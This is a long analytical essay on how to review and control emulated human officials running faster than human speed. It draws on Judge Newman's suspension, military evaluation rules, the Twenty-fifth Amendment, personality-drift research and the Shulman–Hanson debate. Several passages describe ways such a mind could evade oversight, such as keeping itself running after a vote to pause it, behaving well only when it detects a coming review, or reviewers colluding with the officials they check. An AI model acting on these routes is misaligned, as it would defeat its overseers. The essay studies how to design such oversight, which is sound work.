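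Chief Justice John Roberts finally moved the case to the Eleventh Circuit in Atlanta in August 2026, and the public learned of it on October 6. Under the courts' rules, only a chief judge or a judicial council can ask him to do this, so the request presumably came from the Federal Circuit. Perez (2026), in *Oldest federal judge, 99, gets new shot at proving whether or not*, reported that the transfer gives Newman, now 99, another chance to argue for reinstatement. Kass (2026), in *Uncertainty Surrounds Judge Newman's 11th Circ. Transfer*, still described her as suspended and reported that lawyers were worried about how open the proceeding would be. A House Republican has introduced a bill to reform the system, and Law360's *Newman Saga Prompts Bill To Limit Judicial Suspensions* describes the bill as a response to her case.

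### Commanders who used psychiatrists as a punishment

Newman's lawyers suggested that the inquiry into her fitness was reprisal, but nobody has proved it. Congress was worried enough about such reprisals in the armed forces to pass a law. Suppose a sailor reports that her unit is claiming pay for drills nobody attended, and her captain orders her to see a psychiatrist. Even if the psychiatrist finds nothing wrong, the captain has publicly cast doubt on her sanity, and people may take her complaint less seriously.

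After service members accused commanders of doing this, Congress set out a procedure in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1993. Except in an emergency, a commander had to consult a mental health professional before ordering an evaluation. The commander then had to give the service member written reasons and at least two business days to talk to a lawyer, an inspector general or a chaplain. The service member could also get a second opinion from a clinician of their choice, at their own expense.

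At the end of 2011 Congress replaced these rules with a shorter law. It kept the ban on using evaluations to retaliate against whistleblowers, and directed the Pentagon to reduce the stigma of mental health care and treat it more like other medical care. The older procedure had made a referral resemble the start of a legal case, which protected sailors from vindictive captains but probably also discouraged decent commanders from referring people who needed help. Strong protections against false accusations usually discourage justified reports too, and the harm is greater when people are already reluctant to report what they see, as they were at Bangor and Otis.

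### The president

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement, but nobody certifies the president under the Personnel Reliability Program. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

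The gap exists because a general who could decertify the president would outrank the person voters had chosen to command the generals. Instead, the Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare in writing that the president is unable to serve, and the vice president immediately takes over as acting president. The president can reply that no inability exists. If the vice president and a cabinet majority repeat their declaration within four days, Congress decides. The president gets the powers back unless two-thirds of both the House and the Senate vote against the president within 21 days.

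No vice president has used this procedure. Presidents have used another part of the amendment to hand over power voluntarily, as George W. Bush and Joe Biden did for a few hours while under anesthesia.

The procedure has weak points. The president can dismiss cabinet members before they sign, although not the vice president. The vice president must consent, but is also the person who would take over. The amendment does not define inability or require anyone to examine the president. Congress could solve the problem of dismissals by naming another body to act in the cabinet's place, but it has never done so.

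Displacing a president this way is also harder than impeaching and convicting one, which takes a simple majority in the House and two-thirds of the Senate. The drafters evidently feared a coup more than a confused president. That might be sensible for an elected office with a four-year term, but it leaves little protection against a president whose judgment is failing and who still has loyal friends in Congress.

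### Comparing the safeguards

The table compares the three procedures. For service members it gives the rules of 1993, which protected them most.

| | Federal judge | Service member sent for evaluation | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the review | Anyone can complain, and a chief judge can open a case herself | The commander | The vice president and a cabinet majority |
| Who examines | Experts whom the investigating judges choose | A clinician, with a second opinion available | Nobody has to |
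| Who decides | The judicial council | The commander, on the clinician's advice | The vice president and cabinet, then Congress |
| What the person can contest | The council's order, before a national committee of judges | The referral, through an inspector general | The whole claim, by written declaration |
| How power returns | The judge cooperates, or the council lets the ban lapse | The commander restores it | Automatically, unless two-thirds of both houses object |

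The last row may matter most, because the rule for unresolved cases can decide who holds the office even if nobody ever settles whether the official is fit. While Newman and the council were deadlocked, she could not hear cases, and the council had no deadline for ending the dispute. A president in a similar deadlock would be back in power within weeks.

Service members have the best protection against a biased examiner but little against a biased commander, who both starts the review and acts on the result. Nuclear technicians are in much the same position with their certifying official. This arrangement is tolerable for subordinates, since a commander could usually reassign them anyway, but it would be much more dangerous for an official whose job included checking the commander.

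### Control over an emulated official

Suppose a government appoints an emulated auditor to examine every ministry's accounts and lets the finance minister declare her unfit. Even if he never uses this power, it gives him some control over what she writes when she knows that a harsh report on his ministry could bring a demand for a psychiatric review. Anyone who can declare an official unfit has some control over how the office is run, and has a lot of control if nobody can overrule the declaration.

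The opposite arrangement fails too. If the auditor can dismiss her reviewers, cut their budget or appoint their successors, their approval is not evidence that she is fit, because they may be protecting their jobs. Her speed makes this worse. At a speed factor of *k* = 100, the four days that the Twenty-fifth Amendment gives a vice president to answer would be 400 days for her. In that time she could look into the board members' pasts, draft new rules about who may serve on the board, and lobby for them, while the members were still scheduling a meeting.

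A slow dispute is also worse for an emulated official. The complaint against Newman stayed with her own circuit for 41 months before the chief justice transferred it. An emulated official running at *k* = 5 would experience that as 17 years.

Technicians could pause an emulated official during a dispute. She would experience no delay, but she could not contest her suspension while paused. Running her without the powers of her office would be fairer. At a speed of *k* = 100, a two-day appeal deadline would give her 200 subjective days to prepare. But the government would have to cut her off from her staff, passwords and any copies of herself that still held power.

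Saved states create another problem, because a reviewer who could restart the auditor from any earlier date could choose a version from before she began to suspect the finance minister. The government could call this restoring her to office, but it would have removed the version of her that had those suspicions. The people who find her unfit should therefore have no say in which version replaces her.

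### Ways to divide the power

One option is a separate board with its own budget, whose members serve fixed terms, have not worked with the official, and would not gain her job. This would avoid the conflict of interest in Newman's case, but the members would have less direct knowledge of the official. Newman's colleagues and staff saw her regularly, whereas judges in Atlanta would have to rely on what other people told them. A board for an emulated official would likewise depend on technicians and staff. People would also have reason to try to control the board, so somebody would have to watch its appointments.

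Another option is to require a supermajority to remove the official. If the nine members of a board judge independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of voting against a fit official and a 70 percent chance of voting against an unfit one, the results are as follows.

| Votes needed | Chance of removing a fit official | Chance of removing an unfit official |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 90% |
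| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 73% |

Requiring six votes instead of five makes a wrongful removal less than a sixth as likely, but it raises the share of unfit officials who stay from 10 to 27 percent. Real members would read the same reports and share some of the same prejudices, so the reduction in wrongful removals would be smaller than this. An official could also block removal by winning over four members instead of five.

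A third arrangement is automatic suspension with a quick appeal. The official would lose her powers as soon as a listed event happened, such as refusing an examination or switching off the logs of her work. The suspension would end after a week unless a board confirmed it. Nobody would have to accuse her, and she could not stall as a judge can. But an enemy could cause the event. A ministry facing a bad audit might make her logs fail just before she was due to publish it, and a week could be long enough to suppress the report.

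A combination of these is probably better than any one of them. An automatic suspension could last a week, a bare majority of a separate board could extend it by a month, and anything longer could require two-thirds and new evidence. A mistaken short suspension does little harm, but a long one is close to removal and should be about as hard to impose. Under rules like these, the Federal Circuit's council could not have renewed Newman's suspension for a year at a time by the same vote, and would have needed votes from outside judges within weeks. Even so, a board that wanted her gone might claim to have new evidence every month.

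Any such rules depend on the board controlling whether the official is running. In practice, the people who operate her hardware could pause her without a vote, and an official with enough access might keep herself running after the board voted to pause her. A government could require two operators and a signed order from the board before anyone paused her or cut off her access. But this would also slow down an operator who had seen her do something dangerous and wanted to stop her.

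## How often an emulated official would need review

A board that can remove an emulated official still has to decide how often to examine her. Human programs give little guidance because they set their intervals for reviewers and subjects who experience time at the same rate. In the five years between two clearance reinvestigations, a nuclear technician may fall into debt or start drinking, but her commander also has five years to observe her at work. A fast emulation can have five years in which to change while only a weekend passes for her reviewers.

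### The subjective interval

Let *T* be the calendar time between two reviews. An official running at speed factor *k* experiences a subjective interval of

*s* = *k* × *T*

In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects emulations to run typically at about a thousand times human speed. At that speed, an emulated official would experience a five-year interval in 44 hours, and a weekly review would come once every 19.2 subjective years.

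| Speed factor | Subjective time between weekly reviews | Subjective time between yearly reviews | Calendar time for five subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 days | 5 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 100 years | 18 days |
| 1,000 | 19.2 years | 1,000 years | 44 hours |

The skeptical 2026 memo on emulation put the limit at about five times human speed. If that is right, an ordinary review schedule would be nearly enough, since a yearly examination like the Energy Department's would leave about five subjective years between reviews, the same gap as a Top Secret reinvestigation. The higher speeds in the lower rows are harder to handle. At *k* = 1,000, even a daily review would leave the official unexamined for 2.7 subjective years at a time.

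### Drift between reviews

A simple model shows what such gaps could mean. Suppose that in each subjective year an official who is still fit has the same small chance, *h*, of becoming unfit. Statisticians call *h* a hazard. The chance that she stays fit for *s* years is then *e*^(−*hs*), where *e* is about 2.718, so the chance that drift begins between two reviews is

1 − *e*^(−*hs*)

With *h* = 0.01 and weekly reviews at *k* = 1,000, the chance that she turns between reviews is about 17 percent. This is slightly less than 19 percent, the sum of 19 separate 1-in-100 chances, because she can only turn once.

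The next review may not notice. Drift begins, on average, about halfway through an interval, so *s*/2 passes before anyone looks. If each review detects the drift with probability *d*, it takes 1/*d* reviews on average to find it, and each one after the first adds a whole interval. The mean delay is therefore about

*s* × (1/*d* − 1/2)

If reviews catch half of the unfit officials they examine, the weekly schedule takes an average of 29 subjective years to detect an official who has become unfit. For the board, that is a week and a half. Even if reviews caught every unfit official, detection would take an average of nearly ten subjective years because of the wait for the next review.

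Suppose also that the government replaces each official with a fit one as soon as it finds her unfit. An average term would be 100 fit years followed by 29 unfit ones, so an unfit official would hold the office about 22 percent of the time. With a review every subjective month, the unfit period would fall to six subjective weeks and the share of time to about 0.1 percent.

The delay formula assumes that each review starts from scratch. If later reviewers rely on the first one's file, the delay will be longer.

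### Nobody knows the hazard

The value of 0.01 is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The nuclear program's removal rate, 2.9 percent in 1990, would be a poor substitute because it includes mistaken removals and leaves out unfit people the program missed. It also counts people when a commander removed them, which may have been years after they changed.

The rate for espionage is very different. Known spies amount to fewer than one in a million clearance holders per year. Undiscovered spies would raise that rate, but probably not by much more than a factor of ten.

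These rates differ by a factor of tens of thousands because one is the chance of losing a commander's confidence and the other is the chance of committing a serious crime and being caught. On the weekly schedule at *k* = 1,000, the first would give a chance of drift between reviews of a little over 40 percent, and the second about 1 in 50,000. A government therefore has to define "unfit" before it can sensibly decide how often to review an emulated official.

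### How much adults change over decades

Studies that follow ordinary people for many years offer another way to think about drift. Most of them measure the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent analysis, combines data on 166,971 people from eight long-running surveys in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands.

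Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48. (About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) The yearly changes are tiny. At its average rate, extraversion would fall by about a fifth of a standard deviation over the 19 years an emulated official would experience between weekly reviews.

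Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime. The respondents rated personality as more stable than nearly everything else on the list, including income and life satisfaction, but in the surveys it changed about as much as many of those things. People choosing someone to emulate may make the same mistake and expect her character not to change.

Replication Index's *Open SOEP* (2019), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, found no significant personality change in the German survey over 12 years. This disagrees only slightly with the larger analysis, which includes the same survey. At that analysis's average yearly rates, the traits would move by only 0.03 to 0.13 standard deviations in 12 years.

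The correlation between people's scores at two dates is a better measure of drift than the change in the average score. If half of all officials grew kinder with age and the other half grew crueler by the same amount, the average would not change. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place relative to the others, and 0 means that the first score does not help predict the second.

Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for 12 years and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.80 between their personality scores at the start and end. If change continued at the same rate, the correlations after 19 years would be about 0.5 to 0.7. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) reanalyzed some early studies and estimated a correlation of 0.96 after one year, which implies 0.65 after ten years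 and about 0.45 after 19. At 0.45, people who started one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness would, on average, be less than half a standard deviation above it 19 years later.

These extrapolations probably exaggerate the drift. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports average correlations of 0.68 over the first three years of training and 0.69 over the next three. If change continued at a constant rate and the questionnaires were exact, the correlation over all six years would be 0.47, but the observed correlation was 0.56. Measurement error lowers every correlation, even between tests a month apart, and allowing for it would put the students' true six-year correlation nearer 0.7.

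The same students' average agreeableness also rose by 0.72 standard deviations in six years, more than three times the lifetime change in the large surveys. Some of the increase may come from students learning how a doctor is supposed to answer a questionnaire. But it still suggests that a demanding role can change people faster than age does, and an emulated official would be in a demanding role almost continuously.

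None of these traits is the same as fitness for office, since an official can become more introverted and stay honest. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, found that measures of maladaptive traits were less stable than measures of ordinary ones. That is discouraging, because a reviewer would worry about the maladaptive traits. Evidence on values is thinner. The closest thing to a value in the large surveys is how important people consider religion. Adding up all the rises and falls, the average rating changed less over the lifespan than any of the other 31 variables. That is mildly reassuring, but someone can consider religion just as important as before and still change her mind about what it requires.

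Age may also make personality more stable for a while. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* summarizes earlier research in which people's relative standing on personality traits became more stable until late adulthood and then less stable in old age. This research doesn't show whether an emulation that never grew physically old would keep the stability of a 65-year-old or lose it anyway.

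Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years, lists four things that change people's values: bodily conditions such as hunger, aging, social pressure, and new information or arguments. The designers of an emulated official might be able to remove the first two. Social pressure and new information or arguments would still affect her, and at a thousand times human speed she would encounter a thousand years of arguments in each calendar year.

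Based on the human evidence, I think most officials would be recognizably the same after 19 years, but a minority would have changed in ways that mattered. The evidence covers only about 75 years of adult life, and an official at *k* = 1,000 would pass that point in her first month.

### Isolation

The long surveys followed people who mostly lived among family, friends and colleagues. A very fast official might have none of these, and the closest human comparison is with crews who spend months in isolation.

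In the Mars500 experiment of 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spaceship in Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues tested them every week and published the psychological results in 2014. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93 percent of the weeks. Another slept badly for much of the mission and was often less alert as a result. Two showed no disturbance or distress. All six had passed careful selection, but it did not reveal who would cope.

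The crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with one another. An emulated official's reviewers would be in mission control's position, far away, slow to reply and asking for reports. The official might come to resent them, and they might well mistake that resentment for disloyalty, though it could eventually become disloyalty.

Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues found that about 5 percent of 313 people who had spent a winter at American stations in Antarctica met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. That is close to the highest figure for treatment on two-month submarine patrols. If every case counted as drift, the hazard would be several times the assumed 1 percent a year. But many of the disorders were problems of mood, sleep or adjustment, which often lift when people go home, while drift in the model is permanent.

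These studies are small, and all the crews had company and a date for going home. An official at *k* = 1,000 would live through the length of Mars500 in twelve and a half hours, perhaps alone and with no such date. Her managers could slow her to human speed for an evening with her old friends, but four hours of that would take up about 167 days of her working time, so they would be tempted to cancel it.

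### Hanson on minds that age by learning

Hanson gives a reason to expect the hazard to rise with subjective age. He thinks that any complex system that adapts to its circumstances, including a brain, becomes more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. He concludes that emulations would have to retire within a few subjective centuries because they could no longer compete with younger ones. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he estimates that a useful career lasts perhaps one subjective century. He told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that this takes about a month at the speed he considers typical for emulations.

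Hanson relies heavily on a comparison with software. Old programs tend to become difficult to change, and their owners eventually start again. *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, answers the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who had pointed out that Linux and the Apache web server have become more flexible after decades of patching. Hanson replied by distinguishing a system's content, which is easy to add to, from its architecture, the part that other things depend on. Linux has lasted, in his view, because its architecture suited a problem that stayed much the same. A system that needs a different architecture usually has to be rebuilt from scratch.

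If Hanson is right, how often an official needs review depends a lot on the job. An auditor who checks the same kind of accounts for two hundred subjective years may be in the position of Linux, while a disaster minister who keeps facing new kinds of emergency may not be.

A reader of Overcoming Bias raised a more basic objection in *Can you think of exceptions?*. Muscle and liver cells also decline with age, although their tasks never change, so the brain probably ages from the same biological causes. An emulation that did not copy those causes might not decline at all. Human evidence can't easily settle this, because every old mind so far has been in an old brain. Hanson's view seems plausible to me for skills but much less certain for judgment, and his figure of about a century is a guess.

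Fragility in Hanson's sense is also different from disloyalty. He expects older emulations, like older people in general, to lie less, commit fewer crimes and be less neurotic. A 150-year-old official who could no longer cope with anything new might therefore score highest in a review that checked only for dishonesty, so reviewers would also have to give her unfamiliar problems.

### What frequent review costs

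These are all reasons for frequent review, but it has two drawbacks. The first is that it takes a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose the government wants one hour of human review for each subjective month. At *k* = 1,000, an official lives through 12,000 subjective months in a calendar year, so she needs 12,000 hours of review. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so one official would need six reviewers, and a hundred officials would need 600.

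Six reviewers may be good value for an official who does a thousand years of work in a year. Together they would spend 12 hours on each year of her service, compared with about three hours of paperwork a year for each airman in the nuclear program. Scheduling monthly reviews would be harder, because a subjective month lasts 44 minutes and each review takes an hour. Reviewers would have to work in overlapping shifts day and night, and the official would live another six weeks during each review.

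The second drawback is false alarms. Suppose a review wrongly flags a reliable official only 2 percent of the time, far better than the polygraph at its strict threshold. Her chance of getting through a subjective year of 12 reviews without a false flag is 0.98^12, or about 78 percent, so about a fifth of reliable officials would be falsely flagged at least once a year. With a hazard of 0.01 per subjective year, there would be about 24 false flags for each unfit official caught, because unfit officials are so rare.

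The estimate of a fifth assumes that false flags occur at random. If a habit such as answering questions bluntly triggers them, the same few officials would be flagged repeatedly and the rest hardly ever. Copies of one blunt official would all be flagged together.

Someone has to investigate each flag, and this may limit the official's speed more than her hardware does. With a false-flag rate of 2 percent, a reliable official reviewed every subjective month gets a false flag about once in 50 reviews, which at *k* = 1,000 is every 36 hours of running time. If technicians pause her for 30 days during each investigation, her average speed will be about 48 times human speed. Faster hardware would barely help, because the pauses alone keep the average below 51. If investigators could settle each flag in a day, her average would be about 600.

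### Choosing an interval

The table compares review schedules for an official at *k* = 1,000, assuming a hazard of 0.01, reviews that catch half of unfit officials, a 2 percent false-positive rate and an hour of work per review.

| Time between reviews | Chance of drift between reviews | Mean delay in finding it | Reliable officials flagged per subjective year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
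| 1 subjective month | 0.08% | 6 weeks | 22% | 6 |
| 4 subjective months | 0.3% | 6 months | 6% | 1.5 |
| 1 subjective year | 1% | 18 months | 2% | 0.5 |
| 5 subjective years | 5% | 7.5 years | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| 1 calendar week | 17% | 29 years | 0.1% | 0.03 |

To choose between the rows, a government has to decide how bad a false flag is compared with leaving an unfit official in office. Let *f* be the false-positive rate, and suppose that one false flag does as much harm as *c* years of unfit service. In an average subjective year, false flags then do harm worth *c* × *f* ÷ *s*, and undetected drift adds *h* × *s* × (1/*d* − 1/2) years of unfit service. The total is smallest when

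*s* = √( *c* × *f* ÷ (*h* × (1/*d* − 1/2)) )

If a false flag is as bad as one month of unfit service, *c* is 1/12 and the best interval is four subjective months. At *k* = 1,000, that is a review about every three hours of real time.

Nobody knows *h*, but the square root limits how much an error in it changes the best interval. If the true hazard were 0.0001, a hundred times lower, the best interval would be only ten times longer, at a little over three subjective years. If Hanson's fragility made the hazard double every 25 subjective years, it would be sixteen times as high after a century in office, and the best interval would shrink from four months to one.

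The formula leaves out the reviewers' pay, and including it would lengthen the interval between reviews somewhat. More seriously, the formula treats harm as building up evenly over time. An official who could empty the treasury within hours of becoming unfit would be dangerous under any schedule in the table. Second signatures and spending limits would protect the treasury better than more frequent reviews.

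### Slowing her down

Slowing the official to human speed whenever a reviewer wants to talk to her could make review easier. She would no longer wait what felt like hours for the end of a question, and the reviewer could watch her react. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so running her slowly during reviews would waste little money.

Frequent interviews would waste a lot of calendar time. If an official who otherwise runs at *k* = 1,000 had an interview lasting one calendar hour every subjective month, her average would fall to about 420, since she would work for 44 minutes and then talk for an hour. Faster hardware could not raise that average above about 730. One such interview per subjective year would leave her average at about 900, so combining yearly interviews with more frequent checks of her records might be sensible.

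Slowing an emulated official just before a review doesn't reduce the time she has already had to drift. It also warns her, because she would see the clocks outside speed up. Ames prepared his gift letter because he knew roughly when his next review was due, and an official who noticed the change at the start of each interview could learn to behave well for it. Technicians could hide the signal by also slowing her at random times, but she would lose more time.

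A government could instead permanently cap the emulated official's speed. At five times human speed (*k* = 5), an hour of review per subjective month would take 60 hours of a reviewer's time a year. This is the simplest remedy, but it gives up most of the reason for having her. The cap would also be hard to maintain if a rival government ran its own officials faster.

### Counting in subjective time

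Another remedy is for the rules to set the review interval in subjective time, such as every four subjective months, instead of every calendar quarter. If someone raised the official's speed from 100 to 1,000 times human speed, the number of reviews per calendar year would automatically rise tenfold. Under a calendar schedule, the same change would make her reviews ten times less frequent in subjective time without anyone changing a rule.

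Scheduling an emulated official's reviews by how long she has run would require an accurate count of that time. The people who operate her hardware would keep the count, and they could understate it if they wanted fewer reviews. The review board would need its own record, perhaps from the electricity meter or a log that the operators could not edit.

The review schedule should also account for how many copies an official has made of herself. If each of *n* copies drifts independently, the chance that at least one drifts between reviews is 1 − *e*^(−*nhs*), where *h* is the hazard of drift and *s* is the subjective time between reviews. With a hazard of 0.01 per subjective year and a review every subjective month, that chance is about 8 percent for 100 copies, but less than a tenth of a percent for any one of them. Reviewing only one copy would miss most of the risk. If the copies tend to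 drift together, a board that finds one unfit should probably suspend the others until it has reviewed them.

Subjective scheduling keeps the gaps short, but it also sends the bill for all those reviews to people who live at human speed.

### Reviewers who run equally fast

The obvious way to supply that much review is to emulate the reviewers too. A reviewer at *k* = 1,000 could interview the official without slowing her down and finish an hour's review in less than four seconds of real time. If each official needed an hour of review per subjective month, one emulated reviewer working ordinary hours by her own clock could cover about 167 officials, who would otherwise need a thousand human reviewers. She would need review at the same rate herself, which would take six people.

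If those six people catch a drifted reviewer half the time at each review, they will find her after an average of six weeks of her subjective time. In that time, there is only about a one-in-five chance that any of her 167 officials will start to drift.

This works if the reviewer drifts independently of the officials she reviews, but she would more probably drift with them. They would be her neighbors and main company, and she would see them far more often than she saw any biological human. Almost half of Malmstrom's launch officers cheated or kept quiet about it, partly because they spent their working lives together. An emulated reviewer might come to see the slower biological humans outside as her officials do, and find nothing odd in the officials' resentment of them.

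Forethought suggests having minds that have changed less check those that have changed more, with supervisors who engage less deeply with the work. A reviewer who had run for only a subjective year would judge drift better than one who had worked alongside the official for a century, but she might not understand a century of decisions well enough to tell corruption from the effects of experience. Limiting how long reviewers run would help them recognize drift but make it harder for them to understand the official's decisions.

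Hanson is skeptical for another reason. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he responds to Carl Shulman's idea of keeping groups of copies loyal through exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of their software. He argues that a large mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it, so finding and removing differences in values could be quite expensive. If so, fast reviewers would shorten each review without making it much more likely to succeed, and *d* would stay low.

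Humans could keep some direct control by repeating a random sample of the fast reviewer's work. She would do about two million hours of review in a calendar year, and one full-time person could repeat one review in every thousand. If she had become careless with a tenth of her cases, the human checker would probably find an example within a week or two of starting. He would take much longer to discover that she was protecting a single friend, because the friend's reviews would come up in the sample only about once a calendar month, or once in 83 years of the friend's life.

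## What evidence a review of an emulated official could use

However often a board reviews an emulated official, it can judge her only on what it can find out about her. Programs for human staff rely on colleagues, supervisors, medical files, drug tests, bank and police records, and self-reports. Most of these sources depend on the official having a body and living among other people at the same speed as they do. The table gives a rough idea of what evidence would remain after emulation.

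| Source | After emulation | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Useful only at similar speeds | Other emulations |
| Supervisors | Survive, mainly as judges of her work | Logs of her decisions and the files she opens |
| Medical files | Change | A record of every alteration to her model and hardware |
| Drug tests | Vanish | A comparison with the authorized software |
| Finances | Change | Accounts of computing time |
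| Police records | Mostly vanish | Network logs |
| Self-report | Survives | The same questions, and copies of her earlier self |

### Colleagues and supervisors

Shipmates at Bangor knew about Drizpaul's drinking because they lived with him, but a human colleague could not live with an emulation running *k* times as fast as a human. If both worked a third of the time, and he spent all his working hours watching recordings of her work played at normal human speed, he would see 1/*k* of it, or 1 percent at *k* = 100. Picking the recordings at random would make it hard for her to prepare, but he would rarely see enough of any one problem to recognize it.

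Other emulations running at the official's speed could observe her properly, though their thinking might drift in the same way as hers. A copy who separated from her a few subjective years earlier might be the best observer, because she would know how the two of them used to think and could notice a change that strangers would miss. But the copy might also be the least willing to report it, since she would be informing on someone closer to her than a sister.

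Supervisors who judge the official by her work would lose less evidence, because operators can record everything an emulation does. People speak very roughly 16,000 words a day, so a thousand subjective years of an official's talk would come to about six billion words, which would fit on a phone. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take nearly 200 full-time readers a year, so supervisors would have to read samples and let software search the rest. The software would at least have better records to search than continuous vetting had in Teixeira's case, because the log would include every file the official opened.

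### Medicine, money and the police

An emulated official has no blood or urine to test, but somebody could still in effect drug her by changing the numbers in her model. Linssen and Koene give the example of a human gene that affects working memory through an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. In an emulation, the speed of that enzyme might be a single adjustable number.

Reviewers could look for such tampering by comparing the running software with the authorized version. This would have one advantage over a drug test: it could reveal any unauthorized change, while a drug test detects only the drugs it screens for, and the Pentagon's standard screen no longer covered LSD. But the connections in a learning brain change all the time, so the comparison could cover only the parts that are supposed to stay fixed. Unless the board had its own technicians, the people running the comparison would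 also be the ones best able to make a forbidden change.

An emulated official's maintenance record would take the place of her medical file. According to Linssen and Koene, halving the time step in an emulation's calculations typically doubles the computing needed, and numerical accuracy can have a large effect on how the network functions. A company that pays for the hardware therefore has a reason to lengthen the steps. That might make the official slightly forgetful or irritable, and neither she nor her reviewers would know why. The board should get the record directly from the operators, since nobody in the Ivins case held all the relevant files. Even a good record would not reveal ordinary unhappiness, which she would have the same reasons as a pilot to hide.

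Bank records eventually exposed Ames, who wanted a house and two Jaguars, but an emulation would have less use for either. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines emulations that start life with certain resources and agree that life will end when they can no longer pay for it. An official on those terms would have a very strong motive to take bribes, because she would die if she ran out of money. The government could remove that motive by guaranteeing her running costs for life, including after dismissal. Even then, someone could offer her more speed, or promise to keep a copy of her running abroad. Extra speed would show up in an account of computing time, but domestic records would not show a copy running on foreign hardware.

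Police records would nearly disappear, because drunk driving and assault require a body. The scanned person's record would still be useful for the first appointment, but it would become less useful with each subjective year the emulation lived.

Reviewers could still use self-report, but it would keep all its weaknesses, and the official could not report a change that someone had made without her knowledge. Reviewers could also run a copy of her saved on the day of her appointment, show it some of her recent decisions without saying who made them, and ask whether it would defend them. If the copy were appalled, reviewers would still have to find out whether the official had become corrupt or had learned something since her appointment that the copy did not know.

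### Shulman's proposal

Copies also allow a more radical approach, which is to test the stored official thoroughly and never let a working copy grow old. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how emulations might form a superorganism, a group of related emulations each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. The argument includes a method for producing emulations with trusted motives.

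Technicians first save the state of an emulation, so that every copy started from it begins with the same motives, loyalties and dispositions. Examiners then test copies exhaustively, using psychological tests and staged situations, and observe their software directly, until they have a clear picture of the copies' loyalties. What they learn should hold for any other copy when it starts. Other copies do the work. Each has consented to deletion after a limited time, before different experiences can change its values, and a fresh copy from the same saved state then replaces it.

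Shulman thinks a government could staff a whole army, bureaucracy and police force this way. Two countries that distrusted each other could also form joint inspection teams from their copies and regularly return the inspectors to a saved state, so that neither side could use what the inspectors had seen to plan an attack. This is mainly a forecast of where competition would push emulations, and he acknowledges that the same method could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

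The proposal compares well with frequent review as protection against drift. In the last section's model, a review every subjective month that caught half of unfit officials would find a drifted one after six weeks on average. If a fresh copy took over every month instead, a drifted official would serve for about two weeks on average before she was deleted. Nobody would have to notice that she had changed, and there would be no false alarms.

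An official who was regularly reset to the same saved state could not learn from her work. An auditor reset every month, for example, would have to pick up each investigation from her predecessor's notes. For longer tasks, Shulman suggests saving a new state after a copy has learned what the job requires, and making the working copies from that. But the new state would include experiences that the tested one did not, so examiners would have to test it too. The scheme would then become periodic review again, with copies as its subjects.

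### Hanson's reply

Hanson doubts that anyone could easily find and remove differences in values, and also objects that short-lived copies of one mind would be bad at improving. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be unable to merge what they have learned into a single mind. A government that insisted on one central version would get an official who was tolerable at everything but worse at each job than a specialist. The objection matters a lot for a disaster minister, but much less for an auditor who does the same narrow job every month.

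His second objection is that selecting for more loyalty would probably damage something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to work in loyal teams. This is reasonable, but it is only a guess, because evolution never selected for people who could audit a ministry or accept a scheduled deletion.

He also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade can provide most of the benefits Shulman wants from shared values, and do so more easily. He points out that companies and armies manage to coordinate even though loyalty is strong in their small groups and much weaker in their large ones. This may well be right for an economy of emulated workers, but it helps less with emulated officials. Somebody has to enforce contracts, and in a government of emulations the enforcers would be among the people whose loyalty was in doubt.

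Hanson concedes that workers trained for the same task would often be copies of one highly trained emulation and would coordinate somewhat better as a result, so he and Shulman disagree mostly about scale. Shulman's method could work for a single office staffed by a few hundred copies of one person, even if Hanson is right about larger groups.

### How long a test result lasts

Suppose examiners knew for certain that an emulated treasurer was honest when they saved her. At the last section's assumed hazard of 1 percent per subjective year, a copy would have a 99 percent chance of still being fit after one year but only a 37 percent chance after a subjective century, which takes about five weeks of calendar time at *k* = 1,000. More tests of the saved state would not raise either figure, because both depend on what happens to her afterward. Tests of the saved state are therefore good evidence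 about a copy that works for an afternoon but poor evidence about one that holds office for a term.

Real examiners would also never be certain about the morning itself. They would have only a record of trials that the copies had passed.

### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the chance that the official fails any one trial, for instance by accepting a staged bribe. If the trials are independent, the chance that she passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. The borderline value is the solution of

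(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

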